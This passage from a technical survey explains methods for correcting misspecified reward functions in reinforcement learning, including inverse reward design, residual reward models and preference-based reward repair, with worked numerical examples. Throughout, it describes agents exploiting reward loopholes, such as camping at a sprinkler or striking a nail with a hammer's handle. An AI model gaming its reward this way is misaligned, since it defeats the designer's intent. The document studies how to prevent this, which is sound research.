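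An experiment in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows the same reversal with a posterior inferred from demonstrations. The shortest path to a goal crossed a tile of unknown reward. When the agent planned with the posterior average, it valued crossing the tile at 8.0 and going around it at 5.2. Planning with the average minus two standard deviations lowered the value of crossing to 2.7, and the agent went around.

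Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used worst-case planning over reward weights sampled from the posterior. The planner can pick the worst sample once for the whole trajectory or separately at each step. Picking it at each step is more pessimistic, but it was also substantially more robust, probably because the samples represent the posterior only roughly. With the per-step method, one sample with a low lava weight is enough to keep the robot off lava. If the planner picks only one sample for the whole trajectory, that sample has to capture the worst case for every type of terrain at once.

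Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, because the zero of a reward scale is arbitrary. Suppose the robot chooses between two actions, and the features are shifted so that the second has a value of zero under every sample. The worst case for the first action is then below zero if its value is negative under even one sample, so the robot nearly always takes the second. Shifting the features to give the first action a value of zero instead reverses the bias. Of the reference points the researchers compared, the average features of the behaviour in training worked best. With that choice, a robot in doubt tries to reproduce what it would have experienced in training.

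### Experiments with lava and with people

The experiments used gridworlds with a target. Training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. Lava appeared only in the test maps, which were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. The researchers measured how often the robot entered a lava cell and compared inverse reward design with a planner that optimized the proxy reward as written.

In two simple conditions, the robot had features that identified each type of terrain. One tested for side effects, with lava that the designer had not considered. The other tested for reward hacking by giving the robot two sensors whose readings agreed throughout training. At test time, lava gave the same reading as the target on one sensor and the same reading as grass on the other. Inverse reward design reduced visits to lava in both conditions. In the reward hacking condition, a reward based on either sensor would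 have explained the designer's choice equally well, so the cautious robot headed for the target on which both sensors agreed.

Two harder conditions removed the terrain labels and gave the robot 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. The designer's intended values were 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. When the researchers fitted a linear reward directly to 1,000 examples of the raw observations, the results were about as good as in the simple conditions. When they first trained a classifier to recognise the three familiar terrain types, all the methods did much worse. The classifier had to assign every lava cell to a familiar type, and it sometimes labelled one as the target.

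These results show that the robot can avoid unfamiliar terrain without a feature for it, but the test was favourable to the method. The researchers chose the planning variant after comparing several on the two simple conditions, and no person wrote any of the rewards.

*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) tested the same model of the designer on people. Participants used sliders to set the weights of either one reward for all the training environments or a separate reward for each. The system treated the separate rewards as evidence about a common true reward. Across a grid navigation task with 30 participants and a robot arm task with 60, writing separate rewards took 51.4% less time on average. The inferred reward also led to 69.8% less regret (lost true reward) in environments the participants had not seen. The robot planned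 with the average of the posterior, so the benefit did not come from caution. Treating the single reward as evidence also improved results, but less than writing separate ones. The researchers showed participants the trajectory the robot should follow, which made the task easier than real reward design.

### Asking the designer about alternatives

A robot that avoids lava out of caution never learns whether lava is bad. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) reduces this kind of uncertainty by asking the designer questions. In the paper's example, a designer who wants a program that buys flights adjusts the reward until the program picks a good $7 nonstop flight, and never has to consider overnight flights. The finished reward shows which flight is best in the training set but not how the designer would rank the others, so on another day the program may buy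 a cheap overnight flight that the designer dislikes.

In the active method, the system presents a small set of rewards and the designer picks the best one. For example, the designer might choose between two rewards that ignore stops, one leading to a $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. The designer wants neither flight, but the choice shows whether avoiding a night flight is worth $2. The system then updates its posterior as in ordinary inverse reward design, but with less computation, because Z(w) covers only the rewards on offer.

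There are two kinds of question. A discrete query is a list of complete rewards. A feature query fixes most of the weights and asks the designer to set one or a few others, for instance with a slider. To choose a question, the system estimates how much the answer would reveal about the true reward:

information gain = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty that would remain if the true reward were known.

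The first term favours questions whose answers the system cannot predict. The second removes those that are unpredictable only because the designer would have no clear preference. Checking every list would take too long, so the system builds one reward by reward, each time adding whichever reward increases the information gain most.

Mindermann and colleagues simulated the designer's answers to 20 queries in two tasks: choosing among 100 flights with 20 features each, and navigating a 10 × 10 grid with 20 hot or cold objects. After as few as five queries, even small, randomly chosen ones led to less regret in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design. Choosing the queries by information gain improved the results substantially. The simulated designer made errors of the same kind and frequency that the inference assumed, so the experiments could not show how well the method works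 with real designers.

These questions would not have helped with lava. If a feature is absent from the training environment, the weight that each reward on offer gives it has no effect on behaviour there. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) select new environments instead. Their system looks for an environment in which the designer's next reward would be most informative and asks the designer to write a reward that works there. In a study with 14 robotics experts and a simulated car, this led to fewer violations, such as collisions or leaving the road, than using random environments or ones that looked difficult. The system often found environments in which the current reward failed. But it can only select environments that its simulator can generate, so it could not expose a problem with lava unless someone had already included lava in the simulator.

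### Inferring the behaviour the designer expected

A designer can also be wrong about what the agent's actions do. In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) describe a robot with two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one. A supervisor who has confused the switches will reward pressing the wrong one. They conclude that there may be no single reward that satisfies the supervisor's expectations both in the world as the supervisor imagines it and in the real one. The example depends on rewarding the press itself, since the robot can no longer act in either end state. A reward for arriving in the safe state would work however the switches were wired. Still, people often reward steps they believe will lead to a goal, and inferring their intentions from such a reward requires knowing their beliefs.

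Mechergui and Sreedharan therefore infer expectations about behaviour instead of a true reward. In their formalism, an expectation sets a limit on how often the agent should visit certain states. Their algorithm handles two kinds, states the agent must reach and states it must avoid, and takes the designer's model of the world as given. It works in three stages:

1. Find all the policies that would be optimal for the written reward in the designer's model. A state that none of them visits may be forbidden, and a state that all of them visit may be a goal.
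2. Look for a policy that reaches every possible goal and avoids every possibly forbidden state in the real environment.
3. If there is none, ask the designer about the states that cause the conflict, for example whether the robot really has to avoid a certain cell. Then search again.

The algorithm needed few queries because it makes one only when its cautious reading rules out every policy. In one of five types of gridworld, it averaged 2.2 queries on 4 × 4 grids and 14.25 on 11 × 11 grids. A baseline labelled inverse reward design violated between about one and six expectations on average, depending on the grid. This comparison reveals little about the original method, because the baseline computed no posterior and instead gave positive rewards to all the possible goals and negative rewards to all the possibly forbidden states. The guarantee that the new algorithm violates no expectations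 depends on knowing the designer's beliefs exactly, which is rarely possible outside an experiment.

### Where the inference fails

Inverse reward design assumes that the proxy worked well in training. If it did not, the method can infer the wrong reward, as the tomato gridworld shows. Suppose the sprinkler was present in training and the designer could have written one of two rewards. The actual proxy leads to three watered tomatoes and 90 steps at the sprinkler, and the alternative leads to the ten-tomato tour. If the true reward counts only first visits to tomatoes, the two runs are worth 3 and 10, and with β = 1 the designer would have written the proxy with probability 1 / (1 + e⁷), or about 0.0009. If the true reward also counts steps at the sprinkler, the runs are worth 93 and 10, and the probability is almost 1. Starting from even odds, the inference favours the wrong reward by about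 1,100 to 1. Worst-case planning does not help, because the posterior puts almost all its probability on the wrong reward.

Inverse reward design would work well if the designer had tested the reward in a grid without a sprinkler, because the sprinkler's weight would then be uncertain and a cautious agent would water the tomatoes instead. So the method protects against flaws that appear only in new environments. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that their benchmarks don't meet the method's assumption, since each proxy leads to bad behaviour in the environment it was written for.

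It is unclear how often real designers meet the assumption. Booth and colleagues asked 30 experts to train an agent in a simple gridworld, where it had to eat as often as possible but could eat only when it was not thirsty. Of these experts, 53% wrote rewards whose optimal policies departed significantly from the task. Booth and colleagues see their findings as support for treating written rewards as observations rather than specifications. But they also found that 68% of the experts had overfitted their rewards to a particular learning algorithm or its settings. Such a reward may have produced good behaviour with that algorithm even though its optimal policy is bad. Inference that models the agent as a near-perfect planner would then give the wrong result.

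Language models now write many rewards too. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes a common loop in which a person or a language model proposes a reward, trains a policy, evaluates its behaviour and revises the reward. (The paper shortens iterative reward design to IRD, which usually stands for inverse reward design.) A reward that survives this loop has produced behaviour that passed evaluation in training, as inverse reward design assumes. But if the evaluation uses a flawed score, the reward is evidence of what the score measures, which may differ from what the designer wants.

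The true reward may also be missing from the candidates. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if the robot perceived terrain as red, green and blue values, probably no weighted sum of the three would express what the designer wants. Mindermann and colleagues tested a similar mismatch by making the true reward depend on products of features while the candidates included only weighted sums. The posterior became narrow, but regret in new environments stayed high.

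Even with the right candidates, a robot that avoids lava because it was absent from training will also avoid a pot of gold if gold was absent. If the planner uses the starting state as its reference point, a robot that is very unsure of its reward tries to stay where it is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider this desirable, and in a gridworld it is, but it would be unsafe for a car to stop on a motorway.

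### Evidence or a first estimate

Another approach treats the proxy as the mean of a prior over the true reward. Adding a correction term and penalizing its size works in much the same way. This approach differs most from inverse reward design in situations that did not arise in training. Suppose a terrain classifier that has never seen lava happens to score it at 3. A robot that starts from the proxy estimates lava's reward at about 3 until feedback shows otherwise. Inverse reward design ignores the 3 because that score had no effect on behaviour in training.

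But inverse reward design also disregards values the designer chose deliberately. If the designer deliberately gave gold a reward of 50 but never tested the robot on a map with gold, the posterior for gold still equals the prior. A cautious robot would then avoid gold, even though its designer explicitly asked for it. Treating the proxy as a first estimate keeps both deliberate and accidental values, so it is the better choice when the designer has thought carefully about untested situations. Inverse reward design is better when the proxy's values for those situations are arbitrary.

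Inverse reward design also needs a separate prior, which determines the outcome for lava. In the example with two routes, the robot takes the detour only if the prior gives some probability to a lava weight below −5. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that people may find it hard to supply a prior over rewards, and ask for a single written reward instead.

A recent method keeps the worst-case planning but needs no prior. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, assume only that the proxy and the true reward have a certain correlation on the behaviour of a reference policy. They train the agent against the worst reward that satisfies this condition. Where the reference policy never goes, the condition does not constrain the reward, so the worst case can be arbitrarily bad and the agent has the same reason to stay away as the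 robot has to avoid lava. In five environments, the method achieved better worst-case returns than a penalty for departing from the reference policy. Someone still has to choose the assumed correlation, and a lower value makes the agent more cautious.

Human comparisons can update either kind of estimate. In the tomato gridworld, a single preference for the ten-tomato tour over the sprinkler run would overturn the odds of 1,100 to 1.

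## Adding a learned correction to the designer's reward

A designer who treats the proxy reward as a first estimate needs a rule for how far human comparisons should move it. The usual approach adds a correction term, g, to the proxy:

corrected reward(s, a, s′) = proxy reward(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′).

Here s is the current state, a is the action and s′ is the next state. Training leaves the proxy fixed and changes only g, which starts at zero everywhere.

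Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that a suitable g always exists in principle. However, g must have access to everything the true reward depends on. In the tomato gridworld, a tomato counts only on the first visit, so the state has to record which tomatoes the agent has visited. If the state recorded only the agent's position, no correction could distinguish a first visit from a second.

### Which additions change the best policy

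Some corrections have no effect on what the agent should do. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a family of them. Choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, called its potential, and add

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward of every transition. With γ = 1, the additions over three steps are

(Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + (Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + (Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) = Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

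The intermediate terms cancel with or without discounting. If every run ends at the same potential, all runs from a given starting state gain or lose the same amount, so the ranking of policies does not change.

Designers use such terms to speed up learning. For the bicycle that learned to ride in circles around its goal, Φ could be minus the distance to the goal. Riding five metres closer would add 5 to the reward and riding five metres away would subtract 5, so a full circle would add nothing. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) make the same point about the undiscounted case, where the added rewards around any cycle must sum to zero.

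Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: apart from multiplying the reward by a positive constant, any other change can make the best policy worse in some environment. Other changes are therefore risky for someone who wants to speed up learning, but a potential-based correction is useless for repairing a misspecified proxy. An agent that stays at the sprinkler starts and ends each step in the same state, so with γ = 1 the addition is Φ(s) − Φ(s) = 0 whatever the potential. To make staying there less attractive, g has to be a change that the theorem's guarantee does not cover.

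The converse covers all possible environments, but many more changes are harmless in any particular one. For example, lowering the reward of an action that was already a bad choice usually changes nothing. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises all the changes that preserve the optimal policies of a given task. A learned correction therefore only has to produce a reward with the correct optimal policy, which is much easier to learn from a limited number of comparisons than the exact difference between the true reward and the proxy.

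### How far a comparison moves the reward

Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, derive the size of the correction from Bayes' rule. Suppose the proxy is the designer's best guess at each transition, and the true reward is scattered around it in a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with variance σ². A small σ² expresses confidence in the designer. The probability of a candidate reward r after people have compared some behaviour is then

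P(r | comparisons) ∝ P(comparisons | r) × exp(−Σ(r − proxy)² / 2σ²),

where the sum runs over transitions. The Bradley-Terry model supplies the first factor, and its negative logarithm is the cross-entropy loss. Since r − proxy is g, taking logarithms and reversing the sign shows that the most probable reward minimises

preference loss(proxy + g) + Σg² / 2σ².

The first term favours a reward that agrees with the comparisons, and the second penalises departures from the proxy. In the appendix of Cao and colleagues' paper, one line of the derivation has a plus sign before the squared term instead of a minus sign, which would make a reward more probable the further it moved from the proxy. The final formula in the appendix is correct.

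For example, a proxy might score two single-step behaviours, A and B, at 5 and 3, while a person prefers B. With σ² = 1, the best compromise between the proxy and the person's label lowers A to 4.337 and raises B to 3.663. A is still ahead by about 0.67, so one label does not overturn the designer's ranking. A second identical label brings both scores to 4, and a third puts B ahead by 0.4.

These numbers come from balancing two forces. Let n be the number of identical labels, and let p be the probability that the corrected reward gives to A being preferred. The labels push each score with a force of np, which weakens as the reward comes to agree with them. The penalty pushes back with a force of x/σ², where x is the distance the score has moved. The two balance when x = nσ²p, so the remaining gap d satisfies

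d = 2 − 2nσ²p, with p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ).

At a tie, p is ½. To cancel a lead of D between two such behaviours therefore takes D/σ² identical labels.

| Prior variance σ² | One label | Two labels | Three labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | A leads by 1.59 | A leads by 1.23 | A leads by 0.93 |
| 1 | A leads by 0.67 | tie | B leads by 0.40 |
| 4 | B leads by 0.68 | B leads by 1.33 | B leads by 1.70 |

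The variance thus determines how hard the proxy is to correct. At 0.25, it takes eight labels to produce a tie, which protects a good proxy from a few careless judgements but makes a bad one slow to correct. At 4, a single mistaken label can reverse a correct ranking. The derivation doesn't determine the right value, which depends on how good the designer is. In the main text of their paper, Cao and colleagues write the penalty as g², which is equivalent to a variance of ½.

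Overcoming the sprinkler run's lead of 83 takes far fewer than the 83 labels this rule might suggest, because the agent repeats the same overrated step ninety times. Suppose g can change only two numbers, the score for a step at the sprinkler and the score for a first visit to a tomato, each with a variance of 1. Lowering the sprinkler's score by 1 takes 90 off the run's return and adds only ½ to the penalty. A single label in favour of the ten-tomato tour therefore lowers the sprinkler's score from 1 to about 0.03 and raises the score for a first visit to about 1.08. The sprinkler run is then worth about 6 and the tour about 11.

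The squared penalty works less well when the designer's reward has a large error in one place. Taking 10 points off a ten-step clip adds 50 to the penalty if a single step loses all 10, but only 5 if each step loses 1. Even if only one step was at fault, the fit will spread the correction across all ten until other comparisons distinguish that step from the rest. This is a poor match for reward hacking, where a proxy is often right nearly everywhere and badly wrong at one loophole.

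The bell curve is also symmetric, so the example lowered A exactly as much as it raised B. A designer who expects overrating to be more common than underrating can use a loss that applies most of the change to the rejected behaviour.

### Residual Reward Models

Cao and colleagues built their system for robots that press buttons, open doors and walk. They call the correction a residual, and they start from PEBBLE, the preference-learning method that rescores old experience. The proxy can be a formula written by a person, code written by a language model, or a reward inferred from demonstrations. Training goes as follows:

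1. The system normalises the proxy so that its values have about the same scale as the residual's.
2. A neural network receives the state, the action and the proxy's value for them, and outputs the residual. The system averages three such networks.
3. The agent acts in the environment and learns from the sum of the proxy and the residual. The system stores each transition together with its proxy value.
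4. At intervals (every 5,000 steps in the manipulation tasks), the system draws 50 pairs of segments from this store, and a judge picks the better segment in each pair.
5. The system adjusts the residual networks until the sum of proxy and residual agrees with the judgements. It never changes the proxy.
6. It rescores all the stored transitions with the new sum, and the agent resumes training.

Cao and colleagues leave out PEBBLE's initial phase of novelty-seeking, because the proxy already gives the agent something to aim for.

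The residual sometimes has to supply a part of the task that the proxy leaves out. For the walking robots, the hand-written proxy only penalises leaning, so the robot learns to stand from the proxy and to move forward from the comparisons. In other cases the residual has to cancel part of the proxy. Cao and colleagues asked GPT-5 for a walking reward, and it wrote a weighted sum of speed, upright posture and height, under which a robot standing still can earn half the maximum. The task's true reward multiplies posture by a term for speed, so standing still earns only a sixth of the maximum. The residual has to remove some of the incentive to stand still before the robot can learn to walk.

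They also considered a more obvious design, which trains a network to reproduce an initial reward and then fine-tunes it on preferences. In their test, switching training objectives made the gradients (the values used to update the network's weights) fall to nearly zero, and the reward stopped improving. Keeping the proxy and the residual separate avoids the switch. It also works when the proxy is ordinary code, which has no network weights to fine-tune.

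### What a bounded residual cannot fix

The system replaces the derivation's squared penalty with a tanh function at the end of each residual network, which keeps the network's output between −1 and 1. Cao and colleagues present this as a practical way to keep the residual small, but it reflects a different assumption. A squared penalty applies to every correction but allows one of any size if enough people ask for it, whereas the tanh bound leaves corrections smaller than 1 in magnitude unpenalized and rules out larger ones.

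Suppose the normalised proxy scores a transition 3 points too high. The residual can subtract at most 1, which leaves an error of at least 2. It can also raise the alternatives by up to 1, but if the proxy puts a bad step 3 points ahead of a good one, the bad step stays at least 1 point ahead, and over ninety steps the difference is at least 90. More labels cannot change these limits. In the example with scores of 5 and 3, a residual with this bound could approach a tie but never put B ahead, whereas the squared penalty allowed B to move ahead after three labels.

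Whether such errors arise depends on the normalisation, for which the paper gives two rules. The main text subtracts the proxy's average and divides by its standard deviation. The appendix says the system doesn't subtract the average, and divides only when the standard deviation exceeds 1. If a loophole gives 1 point on 1% of steps and nothing on the rest, the standard deviation is about 0.1. The main text's rule would then increase the loophole's lead over other steps from 1 to about 10, far more than the residual can correct, while the appendix's rule would leave it at 1. But if the loophole gave 30 points, the standard deviation would be about 3, and both rules would produce a lead of about 10.

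A loophole that the agent has only just found would probably produce rare, large rewards. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the residual cannot correct a proxy whose values are spread too widely, and offer the normalisation as a safeguard. Their proxies were already on the residual's scale, so the experiments did little to test the safeguard.

Without the penalty, there is also no term pulling the residual back to zero for behaviour that nobody has compared. The corrected reward for that behaviour is then guaranteed only to stay within 1 point of the designer's score, which is a weak guarantee if most of the designer's scores lie between −1 and 1.

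### Why the residual network sees the proxy's value

A proxy value is computable from the state and action, so giving it to the network as an extra input may seem redundant. But it makes some corrections much easier to learn. Suppose the designer made a sign error, and the proxy rewards the robot for moving its hand away from the button. If the proxy's value is z, the reward the designer intended is −z, and the correction is

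g = −z − z = −2z.

A network that takes z as an input only has to learn to multiply it by −2, whereas a network that takes only positions would have to learn from comparisons how to compute the distance between the hand and the button, and then reverse it.

Cao and colleagues tested a negated proxy of this kind. The agent still learned to press the button reliably, though in a door-unlocking task it learned more slowly than PEBBLE did without any proxy. The bound also limits which proxies the residual can reverse. To reverse the ranking of all transitions, the residual has to fall by more than the proxy rises. It can fall by at most 2 in total, so the proxy's values must span less than 2 points.

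Using the proxy reward as an extra input also helps when that reward is pure noise, because the network can subtract the random number it receives. A function of only the state and action could not cancel that number.

In most reward hacking, the proxy's value is less informative. In the ten-tomato example, the proxy gives the same score to a first visit to a tomato and a step at the sprinkler, so the network has to learn from the agent's position that the point for the sprinkler step is undeserved.

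### Rewriting the code while learning the residual

Residual Reward Models keep the designer's proxy unchanged, including its mistakes. *CoRe* (Ni, Lu and Cai, 2026), also for robot manipulation, combines a reward written as code with a residual learned from video, and revises both. During training, a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, compares the robot's behaviour, so no person has to judge it.

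The code comes from a language model, GPT-4.1 mini. It receives a description of the task and definitions of the variables, such as the position of the robot's hand. At intervals during training, it also receives the current best code and information about how the policy trained on it performed, and it proposes four new versions. The system keeps the version with the highest score on

agreement = the share of stored comparisons in which the code gives the preferred segment a higher total.

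This test takes little compute because it doesn't require a new policy for each version. It also changes what counts as a good reward. Ni and colleagues describe a robot driving a nail with a hammer. When they selected code by how far the nail went in, the winning code put most of its weight on the nail, and the robot could score well by striking with the handle. A comparison that favours using the hammer's head lowers such code's score. But the stored segments show only what the robot has already done, so a loophole it hasn't yet found doesn't lower any version's score.

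The residual is a network that scores images. In the hammer task and similar ones, the system draws 20 pairs of segments every 4,000 steps and sends a few frames from each segment to Gemini 2.0 Flash, along with the task description and pictures of the start and the goal. Gemini picks the better segment or labels the two incomparable, and the residual does not train on incomparable pairs. Gemini also estimates how much each frame matters. The residual's loss combines the usual cross-entropy with a term that keeps the predicted rewards roughly proportional to these estimates, which helps locate the good or bad moment within a segment.

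Finally, the system limits the code's reward and the residual to between −0.5 and 0.5 each and adds them. This prevents either part from dominating the sum because of its scale, as an unnormalised proxy could. The drawback is that the code cannot express that one outcome is vastly worse than another.

The design resembles the additive form, but the loss that Ni and colleagues describe appears to fit the residual to the comparisons without first adding the code's reward, so the residual is not strictly a correction. Suppose the code puts A ahead of B by 0.8, but the judge picks B in 60% of comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a residual fitted on its own puts B ahead by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A still leads by about 0.39 in the sum, contrary to the judgements. A residual fitted to the sum would favour B more strongly, because the loss would include the code's error. Fitting the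 parts separately does let the system replace the code without making the residual out of date. The regular rewriting of the code should also remove many disagreements before they matter.

The quality of the labels is a more basic limit. When Ni and colleagues checked the model's video judgements against actual progress on the tasks, 51.5% were correct, 15.0% were wrong and 33.5% expressed no preference, so about 77% of the stated preferences were correct. They also made the robot arm invisible in the images so that the model would concentrate on the objects. Because the model could not see how the arm moved, the residual would not learn to discourage a dangerous swing that left the objects in the right place. A person could catch such a swing, but only if they could see the arm.

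### Feedback as temporary guidance

The idea of adding learned human feedback to a coded reward is older than these systems, but its original purpose was nearly the opposite. In a method called TAMER, a person watches an agent and presses a button to approve or disapprove of its actions, and the agent learns a function H that predicts this feedback. Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, tested eight ways to combine H with a coded reward R. The most direct was

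new reward = R + w × H,

where the weight w shrinks by 2% after each episode.

The weight shrinks because Knox and Stone regarded the coded reward as flawless by definition and human feedback as informative but error-prone. They used the feedback to help a car learn to climb a hill sooner, and the feedback's influence had to fade so that the coded reward alone would determine the final behaviour. A correction to a misspecified reward has to be permanent, so shrinking the weight would undo the repair in the sprinkler example. If H took off the full undeserved point at first, about half of that point would be back after 35 episodes.

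The combination also worked less well than simpler uses of the feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2012) compared four of the methods on two tasks, and the best ones used H only to influence which action the agent tried, not to change the reward. On the second task, balancing a pole on a cart, adding H to the reward made no significant difference even at its best setting, possibly because people who approve of an action are judging its long-term effects. Adding H to the reward then risks the same confusion of means and ends that made an agent stay on a ladder in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Feedback is better used to guide actions when the coded reward is right, but guidance on actions alone leaves the agent with a bad goal when that reward is wrong.

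### Treating the proxy and the preferences as separate objectives

A designer may not want comparisons to override the proxy at all. In *Aligning Human Preferences with Baseline Objectives in Reinforcement Learning*, Marta, Holk and colleagues (2023) first train a policy on a baseline reward, then collect comparisons and learn a separate reward from them. They aim to find a set of Pareto-optimal policies, which cannot improve on one objective without doing worse on the other. They used the method with real human preferences in a task where a robot moves among people.

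Keeping the two objectives separate makes sense when both are legitimate. A delivery robot should arrive on time and keep a comfortable distance from pedestrians, and someone has to decide how much delay to accept for their comfort. A single corrected reward would set that trade-off without making it explicit.

Treating the proxy and the learned reward as separate objectives makes less sense when the proxy is wrong. No policy has a higher proxy return than the sprinkler run, so the sprinkler run counts as Pareto-optimal however much people dislike it. Suppose the combined objective puts weight w on the learned reward and 1 − w on the proxy, and the learned reward happens to equal the true one. The sprinkler run is then worth 93(1 − w) + 3w, while the ten-tomato tour is worth 10 under any weight. The tour wins only if w is above about 0.92, and nobody could work out that threshold without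 already knowing how much the proxy overrates the sprinkler run.

Cao and colleagues similarly object that the weights need manual tuning, and argue that a residual avoids this. A residual only partly avoids it, because someone still has to choose the variance or the bound. But with a squared penalty, a poor choice of variance mostly affects how many comparisons the correction needs, so collecting more can make up for it. With fixed weights, more comparisons make the learned reward more accurate but don't change its share of the total.

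## Choosing which behaviours people compare

A comparison can correct a reward only where the two runs differ. In the ten-tomato example, suppose people compare two runs of an agent trained on the proxy. Both spend 90 steps at the sprinkler, but one waters three tomatoes on the way and the other waters two. If each first visit scores 1 and s is the corrected score for a step at the sprinkler, the gap in return is

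(3 + 90s) − (2 + 90s) = 1.

The sprinkler's score cancels, so the label carries no information about it, however many such pairs people judge.

Suppose people compare the first run with one that waters four tomatoes and never enters the sprinkler cell. The reward gap is (3 + 90s) − 4, or 90s − 1. The proxy sets s to 1 and predicts that people will almost always choose the sprinkler run. Under the true reward, they choose the four-tomato run 73% of the time, and the corrected reward predicts that rate only if s is 0.

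### Asking where reward models disagree

Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare the pairs of runs on which the predictions of their reward networks varied most. If three networks put the chance that a person prefers run A at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the variance is about 0.11. If all three put it at 0.5, the variance is zero, because they all predict that the person is equally likely to prefer either run.

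Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used this rule in the gridworld test where the residual method got stuck on the route to the sprinkler. All the candidate runs came from the current agent, and none visited the tomatoes in the upper half. The networks' uncertainty about those tomatoes may have been very high, but the rule had no run to select that visited them.

Choosing pairs by disagreement often improves the reward model. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), an ensemble trained on pairs chosen this way predicted preferences significantly better than one trained on random pairs, although the paper's own method did not benefit from choosing pairs. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) simulated a person working with a robot. Reducing the error in predicted preferences to 10% took 958 answers with random questions,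 563 with questions chosen by information gain, and 413 with questions chosen by a rule called boundary lookahead.

Both papers measured how well the model predicted preferences, but a model that predicts them better does not always produce a better agent. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation. When the disagreement rule selects from an agent's entire past experience, it tends to pick behaviour the agent has since abandoned. The labels then improve the reward in places the agent no longer visits. Hu and colleagues instead picked pairs at random from the most recent trajectories, usually the last ten. Together with two changes to training, this clearly outperformed PEBBLE with disagreement selection on six simulated locomotion tasks. Performance fell when they drew 20% or 50% of the pairs from the whole history.

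This seems to contradict the gridworld result, where people saw only recent behaviour and the agent got stuck. The results probably differ because the tasks do. A robot that walks slightly better is closer to walking well, so feedback on its current behaviour can improve it step by step. In the gridworld, collecting more tomatoes on the way to the sprinkler doesn't bring the agent any closer to those in the upper half.

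Choosing pairs carefully may add little if the current policy already behaves in varied and useful ways. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tested uncertainty-based selection on language models that generate fresh answers during training, and found it hard to improve on random selection.

### Comparing the agent with a reference policy

Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), the correction method that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues propose, takes one run in each pair from the current agent and the other from a reference policy. The designer supplies both the proxy and the reference policy. Each round has four steps:

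1. Train a policy on the corrected reward, which in the first round is just the proxy.
2. Run this policy and the reference policy, and collect the same number of trajectories from each.
3. Ask people to compare every trajectory from one policy with every trajectory from the other, and add the answers to those from earlier rounds.
4. Fit a new correction to all the answers so far, using a loss that prefers to lower overrated behaviour.

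After a fixed number of rounds, the method returns the last corrected reward. In the gridworld and traffic tasks, 19 trajectories from each policy give 361 comparisons per round. The insulin task uses 39 from each, for 1,521 comparisons, and the pandemic task uses 79, for 6,241. The 361 comparisons involve only 38 trajectories, so they contain much less independent information than comparisons of 361 unrelated pairs would.

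The reference policies are the kind a designer might already have. The traffic and insulin policies imitate a handful of demonstrations, and the pandemic policy imitates strategies that governments used. The gridworld policy learned from the true reward, but in a layout with only a few of the tomatoes.

This way of choosing pairs addresses both earlier problems. One behaviour in each pair comes from the current agent, so the labels bear on what it does now. The other comes from a policy that was not trained on the proxy reward, so it is less likely to share the agent's flaw. The choice of pairs also matters separately from the loss. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues gave the residual method PBRR's loss but kept the disagreement rule for choosing pairs, it still needed more labels than PBRR in every environment except traffic.

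### Two small decision problems

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues contrast their single-choice example, in which one comparison is enough to repair the proxy, with a second problem in which PBRR never finds the best action. The numbers below are invented but have the same structure. The reference policy always chooses B.

| Action | True reward | Proxy in the first problem | Proxy in the second problem |
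|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 7 | 3 | 9 |
| D | 10 | 9 | 4 |

In the first problem, the agent chooses A. A person compares A with B and prefers B, and the correction lowers A's score below 5. D now has the highest score, so the agent has found the best action after one comparison.

A learner that picks two of n actions at random includes A with probability 2/n, so it needs n/2 comparisons on average to reach a pair that could demote A, or 50 if there are 100 actions. This assumes that A is the worst action, so that any pair containing A will demote it. If half of the other actions were worse than A, the average wait would double to n comparisons.

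The random learner is also a weak baseline. If it always compared the agent's current choice with a random alternative, it too would demote A on the first attempt. The advantage in this problem comes from asking about the agent's current choice, and any other action would have worked as well as the reference policy's action for the comparison.

The second problem begins the same way, but after the correction to A the agent chooses C. A person compares C with B and prefers C. The corrected reward already ranks C above B, so PBRR's loss discourages any further change, and every later round repeats the same comparison. The agent ends with a reward of 7, which is higher than the reference policy's reward but lower than D's. The proxy underrates D, and neither policy ever selects it.

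### A fallback and its regret bounds

The full version of PBRR has a fallback for such cases. It keeps a list of the policies that could still be the best given the labels so far. It compares the agent with the reference policy only if both are on the list and their difference is informative enough. Otherwise, it compares the two policies on the list whose difference is most uncertain. In the second problem, the fallback could select D for comparison.

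The method keeps the reference pair when the uncertainty about that pair, multiplied by a constant C₁ of at least 1, exceeds the uncertainty about the most uncertain pair. Setting C₁ to 0 turns this fallback off.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove bounds on the true return lost while collecting labels. If π₁ and π₂ are the two policies compared in a round and q is the best policy, the cumulative regret over T rounds is

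regret = Σ [ J(q) − ½(J(π₁) + J(π₂)) ].

The proof makes these assumptions:

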